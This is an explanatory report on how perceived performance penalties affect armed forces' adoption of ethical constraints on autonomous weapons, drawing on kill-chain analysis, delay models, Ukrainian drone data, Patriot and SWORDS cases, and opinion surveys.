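# How Perceived Performance Penalties Shape the Adoption of Ethical Constraints in Military Autonomy

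## What are ethical constraints on weapons, and how can they cost performance?

An ethical constraint on a weapon is any device, rule or procedure that stops or delays a use of force on legal or moral grounds. Examples include a rule that a lawyer must clear a target before a pilot may bomb it, and software that keeps a drone from firing outside a marked area. Armed forces have long worked under such constraints, and the laws of war require some of them. Autonomous weapon systems, which once activated can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, have intensified the argument over how much constraints reduce performance. Because these weapons can act faster than a person can check them, any check that involves a person appears to reduce their performance.

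An ethical constraint may or may not reduce a weapon's performance. Buyers act on the performance loss they expect, which can differ greatly from the loss a test would find, and they may reject a constraint for reasons unrelated to performance.

### Where a constraint can act

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to assessing the strike. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, lists the usual six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. For example, a drone camera picks out a truck that may be carrying rockets. Analysts establish what it is and where it is, and a sensor follows it down the road. In the "target" step, staff match a weapon to the truck, forecast the harm to civilians nearby and seek approval. A crew or a machine then fires, and someone studies the result.

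Some constraints apply years before a weapon reaches battle. Wood and Hamilton (2026) point out in *Winning by the Rules* that Americans use the word "review" for several of them. The Pentagon has conducted law-of-war reviews as a matter of policy since 1974 to determine whether anyone could lawfully use a weapon. Senior officials separately decide, before development and again before fielding, whether certain autonomous weapons satisfy department policy. Testers establish what the weapon can do. Many states are also bound by Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. These reviews don't make crews pause in battle, but they can delay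 a weapon or prevent it from reaching them.

Before a mission, commanders set limits on which targets a weapon may and may not attack, where it may operate, and for how long. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the main American policy on autonomous weapons, requires a system to complete its engagements within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must break off or get further input from an operator. These limits add no delay at the moment of firing, but they depend on facts that can become outdated. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm after a particular tank formation, which scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and nobody can say with confidence whether the original order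 still covers a hunt for single tanks.

At the moment of firing, the constraint is either a person's approval or a veto by software. The Cove article describes a hypothetical commander who has ninety seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an AI system, with thirty seconds for the legal officer's advice. It also proposes that a second officer should have to agree to AI-recommended strikes above a chosen threshold, such as a level of expected civilian harm, and that each unit should set in advance the maximum delay this may add. The best-known proposal for a software veto is the roboticist Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, a component that checks each lethal action against coded rules. Other software only issues warnings. After a US strike hit a school in Minab, Iran, Palantir updated Maven, the US military's targeting software, to re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag reasons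 to disqualify it, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Drone Wars UK's *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing*.

Logs and investigations come last. The Cove article suggests keeping a record of every AI-recommended strike that includes the model's name, its stated confidence and the evidence people used to verify the target. A record can help prevent later bad strikes, though it cannot stop the one it describes. Officers who expect an inquiry have a reason to take care, and investigators can find the fault that led to a bad strike.

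### Approving a strike and supervising one

Writers on the subject usually describe the human role by its place in a "loop", and *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) gives the common definitions. With a human in the loop, the machine uses force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while a person watches and can override it. With a human out of the loop, it acts without human input.

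If the operator does nothing, a weapon that needs approval holds its fire, while a weapon under supervision goes ahead. When approval is required, the force therefore loses a target if the operator is slow, distracted or unreachable. Under supervision, the same lapse may kill someone who was never a lawful target.

Under U.S. Department of Defense definitions, a *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A specific group could be one particular formation of tanks, but not every tank of a given model. An *operator-supervised autonomous* weapon selects its own targets, but an operator can stop an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable. The broader category of *autonomous* weapons also includes those that nobody supervises.

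These categories describe a machine's use as much as its design. According to Just Security, the drone maker Anduril has marketed its Altius as having an operator on the loop, but in a 2023 interview the company's chief executive said the operator makes the final call to attack or abort. If so, part of the constraint is procedural, and an army could loosen it without buying a new drone.

DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, would drop the "loop" terms altogether. Which term applies depends on how the task is defined. A driver using adaptive cruise control is "in the loop" if the task is driving the car, but "on the loop" if the task is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The terms also set no standard for the quality of human involvement, so an officer who approves every recommendation without reading it still counts as "in the loop".

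The American standard, Pentagon Directive 3000.09, requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. It does not require a person to approve each strike or to supervise every weapon as it operates. A commander can exercise judgment hours before a strike, by choosing the area, the time and the type of target and then launching. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that no one can override after launch, and it gives officials a procedure for approving them. A Pentagon official nevertheless told reporters for NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* in 2026 that a human operator has always been in the loop under the directive.

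The directive's requirement of an "appropriate" level of judgment is deliberately vague. According to Just Security, American diplomats explained at the United Nations in 2016 that the right level depends on the setting in which the weapon operates. Watts, in *Written Evidence (AIW0014)* to the British Parliament, describes the standard as "ambiguous and possibly elastic". This makes performance penalties hard to discuss, because nobody can measure how long an "appropriate" level of judgment takes until somebody decides what it means for a given weapon. The wording may also change. A presidential memorandum of June 5, 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). Wood and Hamilton were still using the 2023 text on September 23, after that deadline.

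The UK Ministry of Defence insists on "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This can be either real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. In its 2021 strategy, NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" in all military AI, with clear human responsibility and a way to shut down a system that misbehaves. The strategy doesn't specify when a person must act.

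### What a constraint can take away

A performance penalty is any loss of performance that a constraint causes in a system. Delay is the penalty officers mention most readily. In 2020 testimony quoted by DiNapoli, General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the US command responsible for defending the homeland, told senators that forces had to move from "in" to "on" the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a ship under attack from hypersonic missiles, which may need defences that open fire faster than a human can react. In that case, a rule requiring constant supervision would make the defences less effective.

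However, a delay does not by itself reduce performance. Suppose a target will be gone in *T* seconds and the other steps of the kill chain take *s* seconds. A check that takes *c* seconds loses the target only if *s* + *c* is greater than *T*. If the other steps take forty seconds, thirty seconds of legal advice would lose a target that will be gone in sixty seconds, but not one that will be gone in ninety. The same check can therefore make no difference against a parked launcher but leave too little time to stop an incoming missile.

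A constraint may also block lawful targets by mistake. Consider a hypothetical software veto that stops 90 percent of unlawful shots but also 5 percent of lowful ones. If 10 of 1,000 proposed shots are unlawful, the veto stops 9 of them and about 50 of the 990 lawful shots, which is five or six mistaken vetoes for every correct one. The crew may well come to hate the device even though it allows 95 percent of lawful shots. In its directive, the U.S. Department of Defense asks designers to reduce unintended engagements to acceptable levels while the weapon still does its job, and specifies that a weapon that never fires is not the goal.

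Approving a strike remotely requires a radio link, which jamming, terrain or distance can cut. The CSIS paper treats this link as the critical weakness of today's unmanned systems. The approval requirement accounts for only part of that weakness, because most current drones would need the link to fly and navigate even if no one had to approve the strike. The effect of losing the link also depends on when approval is given. According to Just Security, operators in Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 raid on airfields deep inside Russia, chose the targets on their screens, and the drones could continue after losing the signal.

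Ethical constraints can also add weight, expense and staff. An extra sensor, radio or processor leaves less room for fuel or explosive, and even a small increase in the price of each drone adds up for an army like Ukraine's, which uses hundreds of thousands a month. According to CSIS, a typical strike with a single first-person-view drone takes three to six people, including the commander who decides whether to attack. Human control doesn't account for the whole crew, because the pilot, the operator who watches the sensor feeds and the engineer who prepares the payload would have to be there anyway.

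Reviews delay fielding, especially for weapons that learn from data. Armies want to retrain these weapons' models on fresh battlefield data, but Wood and Hamilton observe that the testing a review requires can take longer than the supplier needs to build the next version. If the algorithms change enough to fall outside the earlier approval, the senior officials must review the weapon again. Wood and Hamilton attribute some of the delay to reviews that start only once a weapon is ready to deploy. Any defect found then forces engineers to rework everything built on top of it, whereas advisers working alongside the developers could catch it early.

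The last drawback is loss of control to an outsider. An AI company may set a usage policy that limits what customers can do with its model. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that early in 2026 Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon responded with coercive measures against the company. Such a case mixes two complaints. One is that a supplier might cut off service during an operation, which makes the weapon less reliable and is therefore a performance penalty. The other is that a company should not decide what the military may do, an objection that would apply even if the limit never affected performance.

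### Beliefs about cost, and other reasons to refuse

To measure a penalty, a tester runs the same weapon through the same situations with and without the constraint and compares the results. A perceived penalty is what users or buyers believe such a test would show, whether or not anyone has run it. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits*, quotes a spokesperson for the American counter-drone task force who expressed a perceived penalty by saying that the task force would not accept "a slow-moving bureaucracy". Bureaucracy includes budgets and contracts as well as legal review, and the remark includes no estimate of how many days any of them adds.

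The hypothesis being tested is that armed forces and their buyers become less likely to adopt a constraint as its perceived performance penalty rises. They could also refuse a constraint for at least three other reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

| Why a buyer might refuse | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| The constraint seems to cost too much performance | Buyers accept the same constraint once a test or a better design persuades them that it costs little |
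| Someone else would hold the authority | Buyers refuse a limit from a supplier or a foreign body, but adopt the same limit as a rule of their own |
| Politics | Acceptance shifts with a change of government or party while the weapon and the constraint stay as they were |
| The constraint does not work | Critics cite unlawful strikes that it failed to stop, and acceptance rises when it becomes more effective at the same cost |

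What officials say about their reasons is weak evidence. Someone who dislikes a limit on political grounds has an incentive to complain of delay, because delay sounds like a technical objection. People who have already decided against a device may also come to believe that it is slow. In both cases, high perceived penalties would accompany refusal without causing it. An experiment avoids this problem if the researcher varies only the stated performance penalty of a constraint. Historical cases can help when a constraint's penalty shrank or was finally measured, because they show whether buyers then changed their minds.

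The most useful cases for testing whether perceived penalties shape adoption are those where buyers' beliefs differ from measured performance. If buyers refuse a constraint that really does lose battles, the actual penalty is enough to explain their refusal. The hypothesis would get much stronger support if buyers refused a constraint because they still believed it hurt performance badly, even though tests had shown that it had little effect. If they knew the effect was small and refused anyway, that would count against the hypothesis.

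## How large are the performance penalties when measured?

A simple model shows why an approval rule can cost one weapon most of its targets and another almost none. The numbers in it are illustrative. Suppose that targets stay exposed for an average time *W*, and that a target is as likely to vanish in the next second as in any other, however long it has been in view (an exponential distribution). If approval takes a time *t*, the share of targets that vanish while the crew waits is

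1 − exp(−*t*/*W*)

A ten-second approval loses about 15 percent of targets when the usual exposure time, *W*, is one minute, and under 2 percent when *W* is ten minutes. When the length of the check, *t*, is much shorter than *W*, the share of targets lost is close to *t*/*W*.

| Approval time | *W* = 10 seconds | *W* = 1 minute | *W* = 10 minutes | *W* = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 39% | 8% | 0.8% | under 0.01% |
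| 10 seconds | 63% | 15% | 1.7% | under 0.01% |
| 2 minutes | over 99% | 86% | 18% | under 0.01% |
| 1 hour | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% | 0.1% |

Delay does even more harm in missile defence than the left-hand column indicates, because the missile arrives at a fixed moment and the whole engagement fails if approval comes too late. In one 2003 engagement by Patriot, the US Army's air and missile defence system, the operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact, according to an April 2026 paper by ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, a policy group). ARI wants Congress to guarantee people at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force, but its proposal exempts defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

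When the target is a bridge or a bunker, the same check adds little delay. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026), in *Beyond Targeting*, put the lead time for planned American air sorties at 72 hours. An hour of legal review is 1.4 percent of that, and it may add no time if lawyers work while other staff arrange aircraft and crews.

Many battlefield targets fall between these extremes, and for them the weapon often causes most of the delay. Jajcay (2025), in *I Fought in Ukraine and Here's Why FPV Drones Kind of Suck*, describes six months on a Ukrainian attack drone team whose sorties took about 15 minutes from request to strike in the best conditions. If targets stayed exposed for 15 minutes on average, the model implies that 63 percent would be gone before the drone arrived. A ten-second approval would lose about 1 percent of the remaining targets.

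The model counts every vanished target as permanently lost, which overstates the penalty if the same launcher turns up again the next day. It also assumes that someone can review each request immediately, which understates the penalty when one person supervises many machines.

### Approval and veto in the laboratory

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper published an experiment comparing approval with supervision. Twelve people searched for targets with one, two or four simulated drones. In one condition they flew the drones manually, in another the software proposed actions and waited for consent, and in a third it acted unless the operator objected. One group's decision aid was always right, and another's was right 95 percent of the time.

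Requiring consent led to clearly better performance than either manual control or the veto arrangement, so it carried no overall penalty in that task. However, the study involved only twelve people, at most four drones and no enemy fire, so it is weak evidence about modern swarms.

Approval takes longer as each operator handles more drones, because requests can queue. Suppose each approval takes ten seconds on average and each drone asks for one every five minutes. With 15 drones, the operator is busy half the time, and a standard queueing formula gives an average of 20 seconds from request to answer. With 27 drones, the operator is busy 90 percent of the time and the average rises to 100 seconds. With 30 drones, the queue never clears. An army can shorten the queue by adding operators, but the penalty is then the extra staff.

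An approval can involve judgment only if the person has time to understand the situation. ARI draws on two studies, one of drivers in automated cars and the other of aids for telling friend from foe in combat. It concludes that people need at least roughly three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding keeps improving up to about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. By the formula above, a check of three to seven seconds would lose 5 to 11 percent of targets that stay exposed for an average of one minute, and about 1 percent or less of those that stay exposed for an average of ten minutes.

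An officer deciding whether a van carries soldiers has a harder task than a driver looking up at a road, so these times are probably too short for many strikes. ARI's five-second rule is also hard to reconcile with its own argument. ARI argues that an operator cannot process and override a recommendation when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, which makes manual and automatic modes equivalent in practice. A five-second pause could therefore impose most of the delay without allowing much judgment.

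For the same reason, quick approvals are ambiguous evidence. People under time pressure tend to accept a machine's advice without checking it, a habit known as automation bias. An operator who approved everything would score extremely well in a trial that recorded only response times. To be informative, the trial would also have to count the bad recommendations that operators caught. No armed force appears to have published a field trial that tested the same weapon with approval and then with veto, and counted both the lawful targets lost and the wrongful strikes prevented.

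### Faster planning leaves more time for checks

Armed forces have published more about how quickly AI can plan an attack. In 2025 the US Air Force ran a series of experiments called DASH, in which software companies had about two weeks to build planning tools. The Air Force then tested the tools and human staff on the same kinds of problem, such as choosing which aircraft and weapons to send against a set of targets.

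| Trial | Human staff | AI tools | Quality of the plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH-1 | Baseline | About seven times faster | AI made no more mistakes than people |
| DASH-2 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Some AI plans had subtle errors |
| DASH-3 | About 19 minutes | Under a minute | 48% of human plans usable; 97% for the best AI tool |

The results for the first two trials come mainly from Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Major General Robert Claude told the publication that the DASH-2 errors were of the kind where a plan sends the wrong sensor for the weather. Such mistakes are hard to spot, and he concluded that a person would have to check the plans for the foreseeable future. The official account, the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, is more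 favorable. It reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that a single change to one algorithm would have raised its share of valid plans from 70 to over 90 percent. The two accounts are compatible if the human plans also failed often.

In DASH-3, more than half of them did. The figures come from Henley's Air Force article, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, which also describes the machines as "up to 90% faster". Cutting 19 minutes by 90% would leave almost two minutes, which doesn't quite match the claim that the tools finished in under one.

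More importantly, the contest favoured the machines. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trials, listed the reasons in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately gave participants unfamiliar problems, and some of the staff were junior, including an airman with two years' training. The company behind the 97 percent tool had reworked the briefing data so that its software could process them. The task covered one of the 13 steps that lead to an executable plan, and Ohlund considered none of the six companies' tools ready for operational use.

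Later rounds have yielded less detail. After a trial in May 2026, Ohlund said that decisions had sped up significantly, but the analysis was still under way (Host, 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (Henley), the Air Force's September account of its latest DASH experiment, describes software that timed each run for the participants but gives no results for speed or plan quality.

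None of these trials compared performance with and without an ethical constraint, so they don't measure a performance penalty. They do show how faster software can make a penalty look larger. Human planning took 16 minutes in DASH-2, so a hypothetical two-minute legal check would account for 11 percent of the total time. If software cut the planning to eight seconds, the same check would account for 94 percent, and an impatient commander will blame it for the delay. Yet the whole process would take just over two minutes instead of 18, and a target still available when the legal check begins would be no more likely to be lost during it than before. More targets would reach the check, however, so more would be lost during it.

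The number of plans creates a separate difficulty. Two of the companies in DASH-2 each produced more than 6,000 plans for about 20 problems in an hour. Reading 6,000 plans at ten seconds each would take one person nearly 17 hours. A commander who wants one plan per problem can have staff carefully examine only the top-ranked few, but then depends on the software to rank the plans sensibly.

The best-known figure for AI in targeting is about staff numbers. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco report that in 2022 the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used 20 people with Maven Smart System to do targeting work that had required 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published their study, traces the figure to an August 2024 paper by Probasco. The figure compares two headquarters 19 years apart, so it also reflects every other change in sensors, networks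 and procedure. The corps's first experiment with the software, in August 2020, did not go especially well, which suggests practice accounted for some of the improvement.

Even if Maven accounts for only part of the reduction in staff, a reduction that large seems to leave room for review. Returning 20 of the 1,980 people to check targets would double the size of the cell and still leave it 98 percent smaller than in 2003. The corps's figure does not show whether the 20-person cell caught as many mistakes as the 2,000 people had. A high strike rate also does not show how long anyone examined each target. US forces hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours in the 2026 Iran war, according to a sworn declaration quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it*, but many teams could have been working in parallel.

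### Jamming and onboard guidance in Ukraine

Ukraine provides the strongest case for a large and real penalty. The most common attack weapon there is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that a pilot steers through video goggles. Jammers make the drone very hard to steer by broadcasting noise on the frequencies that carry the pilot's commands. Russian units put portable jammers with a protective radius of 200 to 300 metres beside valuable equipment, so the pilot tends to lose control of the drone just before impact.

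With onboard guidance, a drone can still hit its target after jamming cuts the link to its pilot. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds the target on the video feed and locks on to it from outside the jammer's range. A small computer then follows the target in the camera image and steers the drone into it. One manufacturer's module costs $50 to $100. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, published in March 2025, reports that such guidance raises the share of drones that hit from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. A target that used to take eight or nine drones often takes one or two.

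These numbers come from interviews. People from several Ukrainian military organisations and companies told CSIS that the numbers were right, but some of the companies it interviewed make the guidance systems, and the study doesn't present the sorties behind the estimate. Pilots may also save guided drones for large vehicles in the open, which are easier to hit. Highly skilled pilots would gain less from guidance. CSIS reports elsewhere in the study that they hit 30 to 50 percent of the time without it, so guidance would multiply their hits by 1.4 to 2.7, compared with at least 3.5 for the average pilot.

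Jajcay's counts of his own team's sorties in 2024 and 2025 provide a rough check. Of the sorties that went ahead, 43 percent hit the target and detonated. Enemy jamming brought down 31 percent, Ukrainian jamming about 3 percent, and interference from other drones at least another 3 percent. If guidance had rescued every drone lost to these radio problems, and those drones had then hit as often as the rest (43 of every 63), the overall hit rate would have risen to 68 percent. This is a large gain, as is CSIS's, and the resulting rate is close to the bottom of CSIS's range, though Jajcay's starting point is much higher and his data come from one team.

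In the systems CSIS describes, a person still finds the target and decides to attack it, so the high hit rates do not show that requiring human approval loses Ukraine that many hits. The onboard computer replaces the pilot's steering during the final approach, which Litnarovych puts at several hundred metres in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*. If the link fails during that approach, the pilot also can't call off the attack when a civilian car pulls alongside or the "tank" turns out to be a decoy. The hit rates therefore count against a stricter rule, under which a person must be able to intervene until impact.

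Even that stricter rule can be met without radio. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's commands and cannot be jammed, so the pilot keeps control to the end. *20% to 70%* (Vivdych, September 2026) reported that fibre-optic drones made up 70 percent of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth, though the Guard is only one part of the country's forces. Earlier that year, Kyiv Independent's *How Ukraine gained the upper hand in the drone war against Russia* had described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia.

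Cable also has drawbacks. Jajcay writes that it can snag on obstacles and keeps the drone from circling or doubling back, and several pilots he spoke to resisted using it. In 2025 a drone with ten kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a radio model. Since then the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from around $300 to around $2,500, according to the Kyiv Independent, while a basic radio drone can cost as little as $350. A fair test of the performance penalty from continuous human control would compare cable drones with drones that have onboard guidance, on the same kinds of target. Most published comparisons use a jammed radio drone as the baseline, which makes human control look worse than it has to be.

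Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, reports that onboard guidance came into large-scale use on short-range drones in 2025 and on fixed-wing "middle-strike" drones in 2026. He credits the middle-strike drones with relentless attacks on Russian supply convoys from spring 2026, and argues that the technology has largely solved the jamming problem that disillusioned Jajcay. People still seem to choose the targets, at least with the TFL-1 guidance module, which can then carry on if the data link breaks, as Horowitz, Dumbacher and Kahn explained in June in *How Ukraine’s Drone Innovation Reversed Russia’s Momentum*. These accounts don't update the 2025 hit rates, so the best available numbers are older than the weapons now in use.

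Drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on December 2, 2026, and Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. If so, requiring an operator to approve each target would reduce their performance, because they could no longer attack where they have no signal. The size of that penalty is unknown because nobody has published how often such drones find a lawful target on their own or hit the wrong thing.

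### What missing or failed safeguards cost

A weapon without adequate safeguards can also lose performance, because its owners stop trusting it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and then an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. In both cases the system had misclassified a friendly jet as a missile. The crew that fired on the Tornado had less than ten seconds to decide.

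After the Tornado shootdown, the Army made Patriot less ready by having crews keep their launchers on standby, so that it couldn't fire unless someone took a deliberate step. ARI, drawing on a 2017 study by John Hawley, describes how this failed. A tactical director ordered launchers back to ready, only to prepare for a possible engagement. Because the system was in automatic mode, the order alone was enough to launch a missile at the second aircraft. The director either didn't know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

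Standby was an ethical constraint in the sense used here, and it carried a penalty because a launcher on standby takes longer to fire at a real missile. The Army accepted that delay after seeing the harm the faster setting could do. But it did not make sure that crews understood what would take a launcher off standby, so the safeguard did not protect the next pilot. Hawley's account gives no figure for the delay, and nobody can now establish whether a better-designed pause would have let any Iraqi missile through.

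The US Army's experience with SWORDS, a small tracked robot with a machine gun, suggests that distrust can leave a weapon with no value. A soldier aimed and fired the gun by remote control, so the robot already had a human in the loop. The Army sent three to Iraq in 2007 and hardly used them. The following year Kevin Fahey, an Army programme executive, told a robotics conference that a gun had moved when it wasn't supposed to. The Army and the manufacturer later explained that the unintended movements had happened in testing, before the robots went to Iraq, and that engineers had fixed the faults. In Iraq the robots reportedly stayed in fixed positions behind sandbags, where a machine gun on a tripod would have been about as useful.

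Fear of a malfunction may be only part of the explanation. Three robots were too few to change how any unit fought, and a slow vehicle on small tracks has limited uses in a firefight. No public record shows how often a commander wanted to send one forward and decided against it.

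## Do officers, soldiers and the public turn against constraints they think are costly?

Nobody recorded why commanders in Iraq left the SWORDS robots behind sandbags, but since 2007 researchers have asked soldiers, officers and civilians which machines they would accept in war. Most of these studies vary how useful or independent the weapon is. They seldom vary how much a constraint reduces performance, so they provide only indirect evidence of whether such losses turn people against constraints.

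### What soldiers accepted in 2007

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems*, an early survey by Moshkina and Arkin funded by the US Army Research Office, analysed 430 usable responses to an online questionnaire that closed in October 2007. Respondents judged whether it was acceptable, in situations that involve taking human life, to use a human soldier, a robot under a soldier's control, and an autonomous robot that makes its own decisions, including lethal ones. The middle three columns below give the share of each group who found each option acceptable. The last column gives the share who agreed that a robot may refuse an unethical order.

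| Group | Soldier | Controlled robot | Autonomous robot | Robot may refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military experience (127 people) | 79% | 70% | 44% | 60% |
| Policymaking experience (69) | 81% | 71% | 45% | 49% |
| Robotics research experience (234) | 65% | 54% | 31% | 56% |
| General public (116) | 64% | 49% | 25% | 66% |

Human control seems to have mattered about as much to people with military experience as to the public. Support was 26 points lower for autonomous robots than for human-controlled ones among people with military experience, and 24 points lower among the public. People with military experience accepted autonomous robots far more often than the public did, but they were also more willing to accept soldiers and human-controlled robots.

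Most respondents with military experience approved of a robot that refuses unethical orders, which is close to a software veto, while 27 percent disagreed. Only 3 percent of this group would have held robots to lower ethical standards than soldiers. However, the question about refusing orders did not mention that a robot might refuse a lawful order by mistake, so the answers show support for a veto that appears to have no drawbacks.

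The sample is also a poor guide to the armed forces. Respondents volunteered after seeing notices in robotics newsletters, magazine articles and online groups. Of the roboticists, 27 percent had a military background, which is about 63 people, or half of the military group. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009) reported that Americans and people with more experience of firearms were less willing than other respondents to let a robot refuse an order, and an army recruits many people from both groups.

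In a 2013 American survey, by contrast, military personnel, veterans and their families opposed autonomous weapons more strongly than the general public did, and active-duty troops opposed them most (Carpenter 2013). The wording may explain some of the difference. Moshkina and Arkin told people to assume that the robot followed the same rules as a soldier, while Carpenter asked how they felt about such weapons without that assumption. A soldier who doubts that a robot would follow the rules could reasonably oppose it in Carpenter's survey but accept it when told to assume that it would.

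### Telling the public that the weapons work

Polls without such assumptions usually find more opposition than support. Human Rights Watch (2019), which was campaigning for a ban, published a December 2018 poll in which 61 percent of respondents across 26 countries opposed fully autonomous weapons, as did 52 percent of those in the United States.

An experiment published in 2016 by Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who later worked on Directive 3000.09 at the Pentagon, tested how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons is. Among Americans who read no extra information, 48 percent opposed the weapons, 38 percent supported them and 15 percent were unsure. Support was higher among people who first read that the weapons would protect US troops or would be more effective than the alternatives.

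In a reply on the blog Duck of Minerva (2016), Carpenter objected that Horowitz had told respondents about the weapons' possible advantages but none of their dangers, such as malfunctions or civilian deaths. She compared this to a question about torture that assumes torture works. Horowitz answered that some respondents had read that the weapons were no more effective than others. He said he hadn't described them as worse because Carpenter's own survey had already found opposition, and he wanted to know whether that opposition would weaken.

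Horowitz and Carpenter disagreed mainly about which answer counts as public opinion. Horowitz's method is closer to real adoption decisions, because buyers hear claims about effectiveness before they choose. Carpenter's objection still matters, since buyers also hear about accidents.

Effectiveness may not be the main reason opinions shifted. *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, an article in the student newspaper The Colgate Maroon-News, covers a later lecture in which Horowitz said that people were more likely to support deployment when the question was about costs and benefits than when it was about morality. He said this held even if they had read that the weapons would be less effective than human forces. If so, an official could win support by talking about efficiency instead of morality, without showing that the weapon performs better.

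Later experiments tested the dangers that Carpenter had found missing. In *Algorithmic Aversion?* (2023), Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka told Americans about the risk of accidents, the difficulty of assigning responsibility, or the indignity of death by machine. The risk that the weapon would hit the wrong target reduced support the most. In a 2026 follow-up, *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues found that people in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China reacted similarly to this risk, and that it made no significant difference whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state.

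These results suggest that the public would credit a constraint for preventing mistakes as well as blame it for losing targets. Some people would keep the constraint regardless of which effect was larger. In *Morally opposed?*, Horowitz and Maxey (2026) found in two American surveys that many people's view of autonomous weapons is a moral conviction, while other opinions depend on results, especially the protection of civilians.

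Support for autonomous weapons also rises when an enemy has them. In his lecture, Horowitz said that moral qualms "go away" when adversaries are already developing and deploying the technology. *AI on the Battlefield?* tested this idea again on 2,500 Americans. Their support for lethal autonomous weapons rose when they read that rivals or allies were developing them, but their support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield did not change. People who want their country to have a weapon may still want limits on it, so higher support for autonomous weapons is weak evidence that the public has turned against constraints.

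The largest recent survey found a preference for human control over lethal force in every country it covered. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports this January 2026 survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Taiwan and the United States. Respondents rated six military uses of AI, ranging from non-lethal advice to fully autonomous killing, which had the least support in every country. The strongest predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI in general is beneficial, followed by hawkish views on foreign policy. People who saw more risk in AI were also more supportive, which the researchers had not expected. They suggest that some of these people regard military AI as a dangerous necessity. The survey included no randomized experiment, so it cannot show that a belief in AI's benefits causes support.

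### What officers and cadets trust

Officers have more influence than the public over which weapons an army uses and how. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 experiment on nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, the schools from which the services draw their future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system that the Army uses in a large war against a peer adversary, and rated how far they trusted it. Lushenko varied nine features of the system at random to estimate how each affected trust. The table converts the five-point trust ratings to a scale from 0 to 1, so one point on the original scale equals 0.25.

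| Change in the system | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |
| Maximum precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |

Officers' trust fell more when the human lost control than when the system contributed less to the mission. If a human check reduced a system's contribution from high to medium, by these estimates the check would add 0.09 to trust and the weaker contribution would remove 0.05, so officers would trust the constrained system slightly more. Sampling error could account for the difference between the two effects. The officers also trusted manually operated systems less than those with shared control, so they did not want as much human control as possible.

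Some of them would trade control for accuracy. One wanted precision above 95 percent from a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

The results also count against two other explanations for rejecting constraints: resentment of outside authority and pressure to keep up with rivals. Officers trusted systems under international regulation about as much as those under American regulation, with average trust of 0.67 and 0.66. However, the descriptions left out what the regulators would forbid, and a particular ban might be less popular. Officers also did not trust a system more when China or Russia had adopted it too. A few said that adoption by an adversary made them less confident, in one case because China might have developed countermeasures.

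The experiment leaves out officers' beliefs about how much performance human control takes away, because Lushenko told them how much each system contributed to the mission. In a real purchase, officers would have to guess the loss unless someone had tested it.

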